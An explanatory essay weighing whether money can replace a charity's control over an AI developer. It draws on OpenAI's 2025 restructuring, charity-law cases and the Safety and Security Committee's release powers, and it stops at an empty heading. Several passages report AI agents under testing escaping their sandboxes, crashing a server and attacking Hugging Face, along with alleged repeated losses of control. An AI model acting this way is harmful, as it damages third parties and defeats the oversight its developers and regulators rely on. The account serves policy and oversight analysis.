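# Can money replace control over an AI developer?

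## What a charity or trust can own in an AI developer

A charity that controls an AI developer (a company that trains AI models and sells access to them) may have to choose whether to keep that control or exchange it for a large sum to spend on its mission. Control gives the charity a say in which models the company releases and how it tests them first. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed such an exchange in December 2024. The nonprofit that controlled its business would give up control, receive shares that press reports valued at about $30 billion, and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

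It is not obvious whether a large enough endowment, meaning wealth that a charity holds to fund its purpose, can make up for losing control of an AI developer. A charity with tens of billions of dollars can pay for medical research on a scale that few governments match, or for safety research that no company would fund. A charity with control and little money cannot fund such research, but it can stop its own company from putting a dangerous model into use.

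OpenAI's nonprofit kept a narrower kind of control and also received a very large stake, rather than making the trade of control for money that the company first proposed. Its record is therefore relevant to both sides of the question.

### Money and votes

An ordinary share gives its holder two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights entitle the holder to part of the company's profits or sale value. Decision rights, or control, are the power to make or block particular company decisions, directly or by appointing and removing the people who make them. A company can separate the two by issuing different classes of shares.

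Suppose a small software company has 100 shares, each with the same claim on profits. The founder owns the ten shares that carry votes, and a charity owns the other ninety. When the company pays out $1 million, the charity receives $900,000. But the founder elects every director, and the directors decide what the company sells and when. If the charity's staff believe the next product is unsafe, they can tell the founder, who is free to ignore them.

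Now suppose that the charity trades its ninety shares for six of the founder's ten. Its income falls by $840,000 a year, to $60,000, but it gains the one power it lacked, a majority of the votes, and can elect directors who will hold the product back. Could it have used the $840,000 to get the same result some other way? OpenAI's case raises the same question on a larger scale.

Control over an AI developer can be divided into separate decision rights. A charity might appoint directors but have no part in their decisions, or be able to veto releases but have no say over prices. It can therefore lose some control without losing all of it, and it matters which decisions it can still make.

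In practice, AI developers separate decision rights from cash-flow rights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of its board but has no financial stake in the company. Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that the company's filing for a stock-market listing creates five classes of common stock and puts only one on sale.

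### Charities, trusts and public benefit corporations

A charity is an organisation that must by law use its assets for a public purpose. It has no owners who can take the profits. In a trust, trustees hold property or powers for other people or for a stated purpose, and may not use them for their own gain. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit. It can pay its shareholders as any other company can.

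The people who run these bodies owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully on someone else's behalf. A charity's directors owe this duty to its mission. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, says in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (Beaty, 2024) that the charitable purpose must always take precedence when a charity and its for-profit partner conflict. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) only have to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests, which gives them far more discretion.

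Enforcement also differs, because a charity has no shareholders to sue its directors and relies on a public official instead. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is registered, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI's nonprofit are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice noted in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Only shareholders can sue over a PBC's neglect of its public benefit. When a charity controls a company, the attorney general therefore has some influence over the company through the charity, but loses it if the charity gives up control.

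None of this forbids a charity from selling. Tax law requires charitable assets to stay in the charitable sector, so in a conversion the for-profit buyer must generally pay a charity fair market value for them. That is roughly the price a willing and informed buyer and seller would agree on. In 2024, Beaty's experts were already asking what the right price for control itself would be.

### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2025

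OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory funded by donations. Its stated mission today is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI raised about $137 million in cash gifts, but by 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need about $10 billion and that donors would not supply it.

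OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that limited what investors could earn. The first round of investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out up to $1 billion. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which also kept control of the subsidiary. Only board members without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

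The nonprofit could now govern a company but had very little money to spend. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to the nonprofit's tax filings, reported by Fortune (2026). It also had a claim on enormous profits if the company ever earned them.

The plan of December 2024 would have reversed this arrangement. OpenAI (2024) argued that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC at a price that independent advisers judged fair, and would hire staff for its charitable work. OpenAI argued that exchanging control for shares would help the mission, because the existing structure did not let the nonprofit easily "do more than control the for-profit".

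The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to object, and both were reviewing the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, after making commitments to the two officials (the restructuring agreements) in return for their not objecting. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

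Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI and a former board member, sued over its turn away from its nonprofit origins. In May 2026 an advisory jury found unanimously that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and Musk said he would appeal, as The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

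The table below shows the three arrangements and draws on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The group, made up of lawyers, policy advocates and a former OpenAI employee, had campaigned against the original plan.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | The December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Say over the business in general** | Control of management | A minority shareholder's powers | Sole right to appoint the company's directors, and a right to remove them |
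| **Say over safety and releases** | Control, as over everything else | No special rights | Approval rights, including the power to halt a release |
| **Share of the company** | About 2% (press report, 2023) | Roughly 9–19% (from press reports) | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| **Profits above the investors' caps** | All | None | None |

The 2% figure leaves out the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps, which could have been worth far more than the shares. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the caps for outsiders to value that claim. The range of 9–19% comes from dividing a reported $30 billion by two valuations of the company, $340 billion and $157 billion. The warrant is a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many.

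Even so, the last two columns show that the Foundation came out of the negotiations with more control and more money than the December plan had offered, rather than giving up money for control. The attorneys general pressed for both control and fair financial treatment, and they had the standing to block a deal that lacked either. A charity without such officials behind it might well have faced a starker choice between the two.

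Compared with the first column, the result looks more like a trade. The nonprofit gave up general control of the business and its claim on profits above the caps, and received a large block of ordinary shares. Those shares and its share rights were together worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The company's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security matters, but they may weigh shareholders' financial interests against it on everything else. Not For Private Gain regretted that this includes the company's lobbying. OpenAI had also promised to reserve AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern, but the new structure does not do so.

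The appointment right is weaker than it looks in the table. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Almost all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are largely appointing themselves.

The Foundation's remaining control does not depend on its wealth. It holds its governance rights through a special share class, Class N, separate from its 26% of the common stock. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its entire equity stake and still control the board. They belong to a coalition critical of OpenAI and raised this as a risk that investors should know about. Conversely, if the Foundation lost its Class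 N rights but kept all its common stock, it would be a large minority shareholder. At the closing of the deal, Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### Why releases and testing are the decisions at issue

A release decision settles whether, when and under what conditions a developer puts a model into use. Before that, the developer makes many smaller decisions about testing: what to test for, how tightly to isolate the model, who watches it, and whether to stop when something odd happens. The restructuring agreements require the company to put the mission ahead of profit specifically on safety and security. A charity that has money but no control is likely to have the most trouble influencing decisions in this area.

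One reason is speed. Not For Private Gain (2026) reconstructs an example from the summer of 2026, using OpenAI's own reports and press accounts. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models inside sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the open internet. On June 27 its staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On July 4 the AI agents crashed an internal server. The company patched the server and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents then got out and spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On August 18 OpenAI announced new safeguards and a slowdown in training, and on August 28 it restarted its largest training run.

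OpenAI decided to carry on, then to resume, and then to restart, all within about nine weeks. It made the first two decisions before anyone outside knew there was a problem, and it connected its models to the attack only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Even an outside charity with $100 billion would have learned of the attack from the news. Nobody could have made a grant, put a motion to a shareholders' meeting or organised a campaign between July 4 and July 7.

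Formal control is no guarantee either, because a right to halt a test is useful only if its holder hears of the trouble in time. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to hold back a model, knew of the earlier warnings. But the committee at least had a power it could have used within those three days.

Many other corporate decisions are slow enough for a rich charity to influence with money. A company that wants to build a data centre or change a law usually needs months and the consent of outsiders, which gives the charity time to hire experts or fund the other side. But a company can decide to resume a test without outside consent.

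The other reason is that a release can be hard to undo. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and no one can recall the copies. A developer that keeps the weights and sells access over the internet can switch the model off, but it cannot retrieve what people have already got out of it, such as a working cyberattack or a dangerous recipe. A model can have a very large number of users from the first day, and by the end of 2024 more than 300 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Harm can also occur before a release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested by their developer when they copied several of the company's private code repositories.

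Delaying a release deprives users of a useful product, reduces the company's revenue, and may let a less careful rival release first. But a company that holds a model back for a month can usually still release it the next month, whereas it may have no way to undo a premature release.

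## The argument that no price makes up for lost control

*Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025) is an open letter from lawyers, economists, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees. In April 2025 they asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's December 2024 plan. Most of the letter concerns the safeguards that the plan would remove, but one short section makes the stronger claim that no sale price could leave the nonprofit as well placed to pursue its purpose as control of OpenAI did.

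That section leaves some of its steps unstated. In full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The nonprofit's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It is not to do good works in general.
2. Whether AGI benefits humanity depends heavily on decisions inside the leading developers.
3. Control of one of those developers gives the nonprofit a say in those decisions.
4. Money can no longer buy a comparable say.
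5. So no price would leave the mission as well served as control does.

OpenAI's statements support the opening steps. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in 2019 that the goal "isn't to be the ones to build it" but to make sure AGI goes well for the world. The company's charter, its public statement of principles, says the organisation must work at the cutting edge to influence AGI's effect on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

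In a single sentence, Hedley and colleagues accepted that a charity could in principle turn money into influence over AGI, but thought that it could no longer obtain as much as OpenAI's nonprofit already had. They gave no evidence for this, but prices at the time make it plausible. The nonprofit had gained its position with less than $140 million in donations. By April 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, so the $30 billion or so that the nonprofit expected to receive would have bought about a tenth of the company it was giving up control of.

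However, the conclusion follows only with a further premise, that nothing else money can buy would do as much for the charity's mission as a say inside the developer. A charity might serve its mission just as well without regaining the same influence over a developer, for example by paying for a method of testing models that every developer then adopts. The case for a large endowment is mostly an argument against this unstated premise.

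The letter also contains evidence that control may not give the nonprofit a say. It cites reports that, while the nonprofit had full control, OpenAI rushed safety tests to meet a launch date, failed to give a safety team the fifth of its computing power that it had promised, and pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Hedley and colleagues answered in a footnote that if OpenAI breaks an enforceable commitment, the remedy is to enforce it. That is a good reason not to abolish the commitment, but a weaker reason to think that control was worth a great deal to the mission, since a charity gains little from powers it does not use.

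### The Manhattan Project comparison

The letter describes a hypothetical charity whose mission is to ensure that people develop nuclear technology safely and for everyone's benefit. In 1943 it controls the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. It sells that control to a company so that it can pursue other charitable work.

Most people would think the charity had made a terrible mistake, however much the company paid. The example distinguishes an asset's price from how much the asset helps its owner achieve their purpose. The charity could get an excellent price and still have given up the only position from which it could affect how the bomb was made and who would have it.

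The strength of the comparison also depends on timing. By 1943 the important decisions were at most a couple of years away. A charity that expected them in thirty years could have used the proceeds to train scientists and persuade governments. Altman said in early 2025 that AGI would probably arrive within the current presidential term, so on OpenAI's own forecast the nonprofit was in roughly the same position as a charity in 1943. Anyone who expects AGI much later has less reason to be troubled by the comparison.

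But the example is persuasive in large part because the charity spends the money on unrelated causes, which was a fair description of OpenAI's plan. Suppose instead that the charity spends it on reactor safety and international inspection of nuclear materials. The sale may still be a mistake, but not an obvious one. That depends on whether the inspectors could achieve more than the charity could have by staying in charge.

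The comparison also depends on there being only one project. The Manhattan Project was the only programme that came close to producing a bomb during the war, whereas OpenAI competes with Google, Anthropic, Meta and others. Hedley and colleagues themselves point out that OpenAI is not the only American organisation at the frontier. If OpenAI's nonprofit holds back a model, the other developers can still release theirs, so controlling one of several developers is worth less to the mission than controlling the only one.

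Competition also gives money more uses. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, suggested in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin that an independent, cash-rich nonprofit could fund a different developer if it thought that developer was safer. In 1943 there was no second project to back, so the comparison exaggerates what the nonprofit stood to lose. Influence is still expensive, since a stake large enough to matter in any leading developer now costs many billions of dollars.

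### Why a fair price does not settle the legal question

When a charity sells an important asset, the price has to be fair and the sale has to be compatible with the charity's purpose. The public argument over whether $30 billion or $40 billion was enough for OpenAI's nonprofit was only about the price.

Hedley and colleagues rely on the Supreme Court of Delaware's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) for the requirement about purpose. The case arose from a family quarrel over a charity, the F.M. Kirby Foundation. Alleghany shares made up about 80% of the foundation's assets, and the foundation faced a special tax unless it disposed of most of them. In 1985 it swapped them at market prices for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. The foundation's directors all held Alleghany shares themselves, and Delaware's attorney general challenged the swap as unfair to the foundation.

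The court said that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". They have no legal power to do anything that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals, and a deal that did so would not be binding even if independent directors approved it.

Yet the Supreme Court of Delaware upheld the swap, reasoning that because the deal was fair, it did not endanger the foundation's charitable goals. This makes sense for the Kirby Foundation, whose business, as the court put it, was to hold securities and give away the profits. One portfolio serves that purpose as well as another of the same value. The reasoning does not carry over to a charity that needs one particular asset. A trust that exists to preserve a certain forest cannot fulfil its purpose by selling the trees at the market price. Whether the court's reasoning applies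 to OpenAI depends on whether control of the company was more like the Kirby Foundation's shares or more like the forest.

Chan Loui took the second view in a 2025 article for ProMarket. She wrote that OpenAI's nonprofit existed mainly to oversee how the company developed AGI, so selling control would abandon its purpose, whereas a charity with a general purpose could plausibly say that it was only changing its activities. A charity needs a court's permission to change its purpose. Under a doctrine called cy pres, the court can agree only if the original purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and the assets must then go to a purpose reasonably close to the original.

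OpenAI might have claimed that its purpose was impracticable because investors would not pay for AGI under nonprofit control. Chan Loui answers that the purpose was to make AGI beneficial, not to build it first, and that a slower developer can still pursue that purpose.

The nonprofit's stated purpose could be pursued with money more easily than the open letter suggests. Chan Loui quotes the certificate of incorporation at greater length, and it lists "conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research" among the ways of pursuing the mission, along with support for research on safety policy. A nonprofit that sold OpenAI and spent everything on AI safety could claim to be doing what its certificate describes, but that claim would be much harder to make if it spent the money on hospitals.

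The 1964 California case *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* shows why. Most trustees of a college of osteopathy, a branch of medicine that puts special emphasis on muscles and bones, allegedly wanted to turn it into an ordinary medical school. The attorney general saw no harm to the public interest and declined to intervene. The state's supreme court called harm to the public interest a "clearly incorrect" test, because a charity must use its assets for the purpose it received them for, even if another use would also serve the public. The court let three dissenting trustees pursue their case but did not decide whether the change would betray the college's purpose.

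In their letter, Hedley and colleagues also cite a case about selling control of a business, but they overstate what the court found. In 2002 the trust that supports the Milton Hershey School proposed to sell its controlling interest in the Hershey chocolate company to diversify its investments. The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania upheld a temporary ban on any sale (*In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, 2002). Hedley and colleagues describe the ruling as a finding that even a control premium, the extra price buyers pay for control, would have been inadequate.

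But the judges only had to decide whether there were reasonable grounds for a pause. The trial judge was mainly worried about the company's workers and its home town, and left the merits of exchanging control for a premium to a fuller investigation. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2007) recounts that the trustees abandoned the sale that September.

So the law does not forbid a charity from selling control. The Delaware Supreme Court also said that judges cannot second-guess the wisdom of a charity's decisions if they are valid on their face. A board that honestly concluded that its mission needed the money would have had some defense for selling control.

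### OpenAI's case that capital serves the mission

On May 15, 2025, OpenAI's lawyers sent California's attorney general a *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, which addressed complaints from a different group, a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders. OpenAI had already dropped its original plan, so its lawyers were not defending a sale of control, but they explained in some detail why the company thought its mission required so much capital.

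The lawyers' argument starts with the cost of computing power. Developing GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power as developing GPT-1 had two years before, and donations could not cover that growth. Google had committed $75 billion to AI, and Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI fell behind, companies without a charitable mission would build AGI, and the nonprofit could do little to ensure that it benefited everyone. They quoted the charter's sentence about working at the cutting edge, which OpenAI's critics also quoted, but left out the words about advocacy being insufficient.

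OpenAI also has a broader view of what serves the mission. It includes free access to ChatGPT, which more than 500 million people were using by then, as well as research grants and partnerships with charities. On this view, growth does more than help OpenAI compete, because every new user receives some of AI's benefits. The nonprofit's shares would let it pay for more such programmes.

The point about falling behind is strong. Control of a developer is useful only while the developer matters, and a charity might reasonably prefer limited control of a leading company to complete control of a failing one. But the argument holds only if humanity is better off with OpenAI ahead of its rivals. Hedley and colleagues had already replied that OpenAI differed from those rivals mainly in its nonprofit's duty to humanity. If OpenAI gives up that duty to stay competitive, it removes the main reason for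 wanting it to win.

The capital in question would also have gone to the company, to pay for chips and salaries, whereas an endowment goes to the charity. The December 2024 plan would have provided both, so the two are easy to confuse. If investors simply wanted the nonprofit out of the way, it could have satisfied them by giving up control for nothing. The company's need for capital might justify a loss of control, but it does not show that an endowment makes up for that loss.

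Investors may not have needed the nonprofit to give up control, either. OpenAI told the attorney general that many potential investors had declined because it could not offer them conventional shares. Hedley and colleagues had noted that the company could simplify its shares and profit caps without removing the nonprofit, and in the end it did much of this. It may have been able to do so because the nonprofit's remaining control was weaker. Lovely (2025), in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, reported that the finance chief of SoftBank, a major investor, saw no real change between the original plan and the revised one. Tyler Whitmer, one of the open letter's signatories, told Lovely that the power to hire and fire directors was "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit had before. The final agreements partly met this objection with their mission-first rule on safety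 and security.

### The case for taking the money

Another argument is that control would be worth more than money if the nonprofit could use it, but that it cannot. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its greatest power over the company and dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees supported him, he soon returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

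Wiblin interviewed Chan Loui about the consequences a year later, on a podcast by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The nonprofit's most recent accounts showed about $19 million in assets, and its part-time directors faced a company that investors valued at $157 billion. Wiblin thought a director could understandably conclude that the nonprofit had lost real control, and that it might do best to exchange control for cash and spend the cash independently. Chan Loui suggested a mixture of cash and shares, and said that investors could make the board's position untenable in the long run by refusing to put in more money. 80,000 Hours went further in its summary, *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, which said the nonprofit's "best fall-back option" was perhaps to get as much money as possible and spend it on AI safety.

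Chan Loui was more reluctant than this phrase implies. In the same interview she called the nonprofit's position irreplaceable, and in 2025 she argued that a sale would abandon its purpose. Her positions are consistent, because a board that is going to lose control anyway should still try to be paid, even if real control would be worth more to the mission than any payment. The money should be compared with whatever control the nonprofit would otherwise keep.

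Wiblin doubted that even hundreds of billions of dollars in grants would give the nonprofit as much ability to steer AI as control of OpenAI. He said foundations working on AI had struggled to give away more than a few billion, and even that took years. Much of the work has to happen inside companies or governments, where grants have less reach. But he noted that some safety research now needs so much computing power that it can cost tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. A rich funder therefore has opportunities that did not exist five years earlier, provided it has cash and not just shares it cannot sell.

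Wiblin also raised the objection that, instead of giving up, the nonprofit could sell 1% of the company, which might bring in over a billion dollars at that valuation, and hire enough staff to use the control it already had. Hedley and colleagues similarly wanted the board's staff and budget to match the company's size. If they are right, the nonprofit was weak partly because it was poor, and a modest amount of money would have made its control more valuable. But as Wiblin recognized, OpenAI's managers and investors did not want a strong, independent nonprofit.

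The outcome of the 2025 negotiations is evidence against the most pessimistic view of the nonprofit's position, but it does not show that the nonprofit will use its rights over safety against the company's wishes.

Another argument for taking the money has little to do with AI. Altman had reportedly floated a payment of $40 billion, which would have put the nonprofit not far behind the Gates Foundation, whose endowment Chan Loui put at about $50 billion. That could pay for much medicine and education. Control prevents harm only if a dangerous decision comes up, the board hears of it in time and judges it correctly, and the company obeys. Someone who thinks this unlikely could reasonably prefer to fund medicine and education, even if money buys no influence over AI developers.

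The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the usual reply in *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* (2025), which is that this nonprofit's job was never charity in general, even though $40 billion could do a lot of good. Under the rule in *Holt*, that is a serious legal obstacle. There is also a moral objection, since Wiblin noted that many scientists joined OpenAI, and donors supported it, because of what the nonprofit had promised. But keeping such a promise also deprives the people whom the money would otherwise have helped.

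It is odd for OpenAI to make this argument, though. The company has said that AGI could transform the economy and that a badly designed superintelligence could cause "grievous harm to the world". If it believes this, it should doubt that its nonprofit would do more for humanity by funding clinics than by helping to decide how AGI is built. The case for spreading the money across many causes is much stronger for people who are skeptical of OpenAI's forecasts.

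### Three ways to understand the claim

The claim that money cannot replace control can mean at least three things:

- **Money cannot replace control at all.** No sum would give a charity any effective say over a developer's decisions. Hedley and colleagues can sound as if they believe this, but they accept that money could buy influence in principle. A single clear case in which an outside funder got a developer to hold back a model would refute it.
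- **Money cannot replace control at any price on offer.** This might be true of $30 billion and false of $300 billion. It might also be true of a leading developer and false of one that has fallen behind. The open letter's argument is mostly of this kind, since it concerns what is possible "in practice".
- **Money can replace control only in part.** A charity might be able to pay for better safety research and independent testing, but never acquire the power to stop a release. Chan Loui's view is close to this one. It does not rule out a sale, because the charity could lose something irreplaceable and still gain more for its mission elsewhere.

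*OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* draws a related distinction between objecting that Altman's offer was too low and objecting to a sale at any price. A higher offer would address only the first objection.

Different evidence bears on each step of the argument:

| Step | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|
| The mission concerns how AGI turns out, not good works in general | The charity's legal purpose and what it promised donors and staff |
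| The outcome depends on decisions inside leading developers | How far competition dictates those decisions, whoever is in control |
| Control gives a say in them | What the OpenAI Foundation can do to delay or stop a release, and whether it does so |
| Money cannot buy a comparable say | The results of grants, shareholder votes, talks with management, divestment, outside campaigns and contracts |
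| Nothing else that money buys would serve the mission as well | What endowments can pay for, and how charities fared after giving up a business |
| No price is high enough | What a sale price measures, and how large an endowment would have to be |

We learn less from failed attempts to buy influence than from successful ones. The foundations Wiblin had in mind were giving away a few billion dollars at most, so their difficulties do not show what a charity could do with $100 billion.

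## How the OpenAI Foundation can delay or stop a model release

The OpenAI Foundation can hold back a model in two ways. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can tell the company to wait, or its full board can replace the company's directors with people who will delay or stop the release. The main public source for both powers is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state's half of the restructuring agreements. OpenAI has not published several documents that the memorandum relies on, so outsiders don't know exactly how far these powers extend.

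### Replacing the company's directors

The Foundation's Class N shares let it appoint and remove the company's directors for as long as it holds them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets, issue more Class N shares, or create most kinds of new stock with the right to vote on directors.

The Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to a material cut in the shares' rights, but it does not need permission. An attorney general who objected would have those three weeks to go to court.

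Replacing directors is a slow way to stop a release. If the Foundation's board learned on Monday that the company would release a dangerous model on Friday, it would have to find and elect new directors, then rely on them to overrule the managers. If the chief executive refused to obey, dismissing them would require a two-thirds vote of the company's non-employee directors, according to trial evidence reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). On the current board, that is six out of eight. Before the restructuring, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough, as in Altman's dismissal in 2023.

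Directors must balance the mission against shareholders' interests. If they conclude that this favours a release, the Foundation can dismiss them, but their successors would have the same duty and may feel bound to approve the release too. Not For Private Gain (2025) made this point to the attorneys general in May 2025, before the terms were final. The final agreements address the problem by changing the directors' duty, but only for some decisions.

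### Which decisions count as safety and security

The company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, so a director who thinks a model is unsafe cannot vote to release it to avoid a delay that would cost the company a billion dollars.

The memorandum does not define safety and security. The duty covers all decisions by the SSC's members, so anything the committee takes up probably counts. Decisions that never reach the committee are harder to classify. Releasing a model that can carry out cyberattacks is plainly a safety decision, but it is less clear whether the same is true of selling a model to the military, or of moving a launch forward by two weeks, which leaves less time for testing. Someone at the company has to classify these decisions first, and if that person treats one as purely commercial, the directors may feel free to weigh profits.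 Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to publish the relevant contract language and to disclose whether the SSC had reviewed its contract with the Pentagon.

It is also uncertain who would enforce the duty. According to Not For Private Gain, as of May 2025 there was no known reported case in which shareholders had enforced a Delaware public benefit corporation's mission, more than a decade after the state created this type of company. The attorneys general are more likely to enforce the duty. They can act against the Foundation's directors if the directors fail in their own duties, and California can take a breach of the memorandum to court in San Francisco.

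### What the Safety and Security Committee can block

The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, not the company's, and its authority comes from two documents. A resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024 puts the committee in charge of overseeing safety practices in "model development and deployment". A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Neither document was public when Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangements in September 2026.

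The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, or can halt a release, even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds, so it does not have to show that the company broke its rules. This is useful because the rules can be out of date. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025. In it, OpenAI promised further safeguards before any model reached a "critical" level of capability. In August 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra model might have reached that level in hacking, but it had not yet written the safeguards. It then said it would update the framework.

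Whether the SSC can stop a test or training run is less clear. Its oversight covers development, so a demand to stop one probably falls under the approval right. But the memorandum specifies only the power to halt a release, and the unpublished contract may or may not go further.

The committee has to learn that something is wrong before it can use any of these powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive any safety information the board receives. That helps only if managers tell the board. The Foundation can also request free access to the company's employees, research and models. If the Foundation and the company disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. This is a strong right, but the committee still has to know what to ask for.

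### The delays that Kolter described

In May 2026, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain, usually critical of OpenAI, called the testimony encouraging.

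It is the best public evidence that the nonprofit's control affects releases. It also partly answers Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen. At the time of the restructuring, he called that control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, what worried it, or whether the company made the models safer in the meantime. The delays may have come before the restructuring, since the committee has had its authority since September 2024. If so, they show what the committee could do when the nonprofit had full control of the business, which is weaker evidence of what it can do now.

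The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. The company may respect the committee's judgment, or the delays may have cost it very little. A better test would be a case where the committee refused to approve a model that the company badly wanted to release and that was expensive to delay. No such case is publicly known.

The closest case may be Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026, weeks after its preliminary finding about the model's hacking ability. The SSC has the final say on such releases, according to Sizov (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, so it presumably allowed this one. Its reasons are not public. The new safeguards may have satisfied it, and its job includes approving models after a proper review as well as stopping them.

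### The Hugging Face incident as a test of oversight

OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody was proposing to release them, so the power to halt a release was of little use. The committee could have helped only by insisting on safer tests beforehand or by stopping the tests once staff noticed warning signs.

OpenAI has said the SSC would oversee its investigation of the incident. The committee could not have stopped the attack as it happened, because OpenAI did not yet know its models were responsible. It might have acted on the June warnings if it knew of them, but by September OpenAI had still not disclosed whether the committee knew. According to Sizov, Kolter had made no public comment on the recent incidents by mid-September, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view of its safety practices.

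California later sued the company and the Foundation. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

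If they are right, though, they suggest that the restructuring agreements are a poor source of information. The memorandum had already promised the attorney general quarterly meetings with the company's senior staff and timely information about its operations. The lawsuit relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which California could also use against a developer that no nonprofit controls.

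After the incident, OpenAI slowed down in August, partly in response to Astra's hacking abilities. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

It is unclear who decided on either pause. Managers may have ordered the August pause under the company's own Preparedness Framework, which calls for it to stop developing a model that reaches critical capability in hacking, but the SSC may equally have asked for it. If managers acted alone, because of the public outcry or their own concern, the pauses show that a developer can slow down without its nonprofit forcing it to. If the SSC insisted on the pauses, they would be stronger evidence for the value of control than the two delays Kolter described.

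The company also now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them. Models must pass review before staff can use them and before the public can. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Safety* news page also lists Control Room, a tool introduced in November for tracking and stopping AI workloads. With systems like these, a committee could stop a test almost immediately if it was told in time and had the authority to give the order. It is unknown whether the SSC can give such an order directly.

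### How bad news reaches the committee

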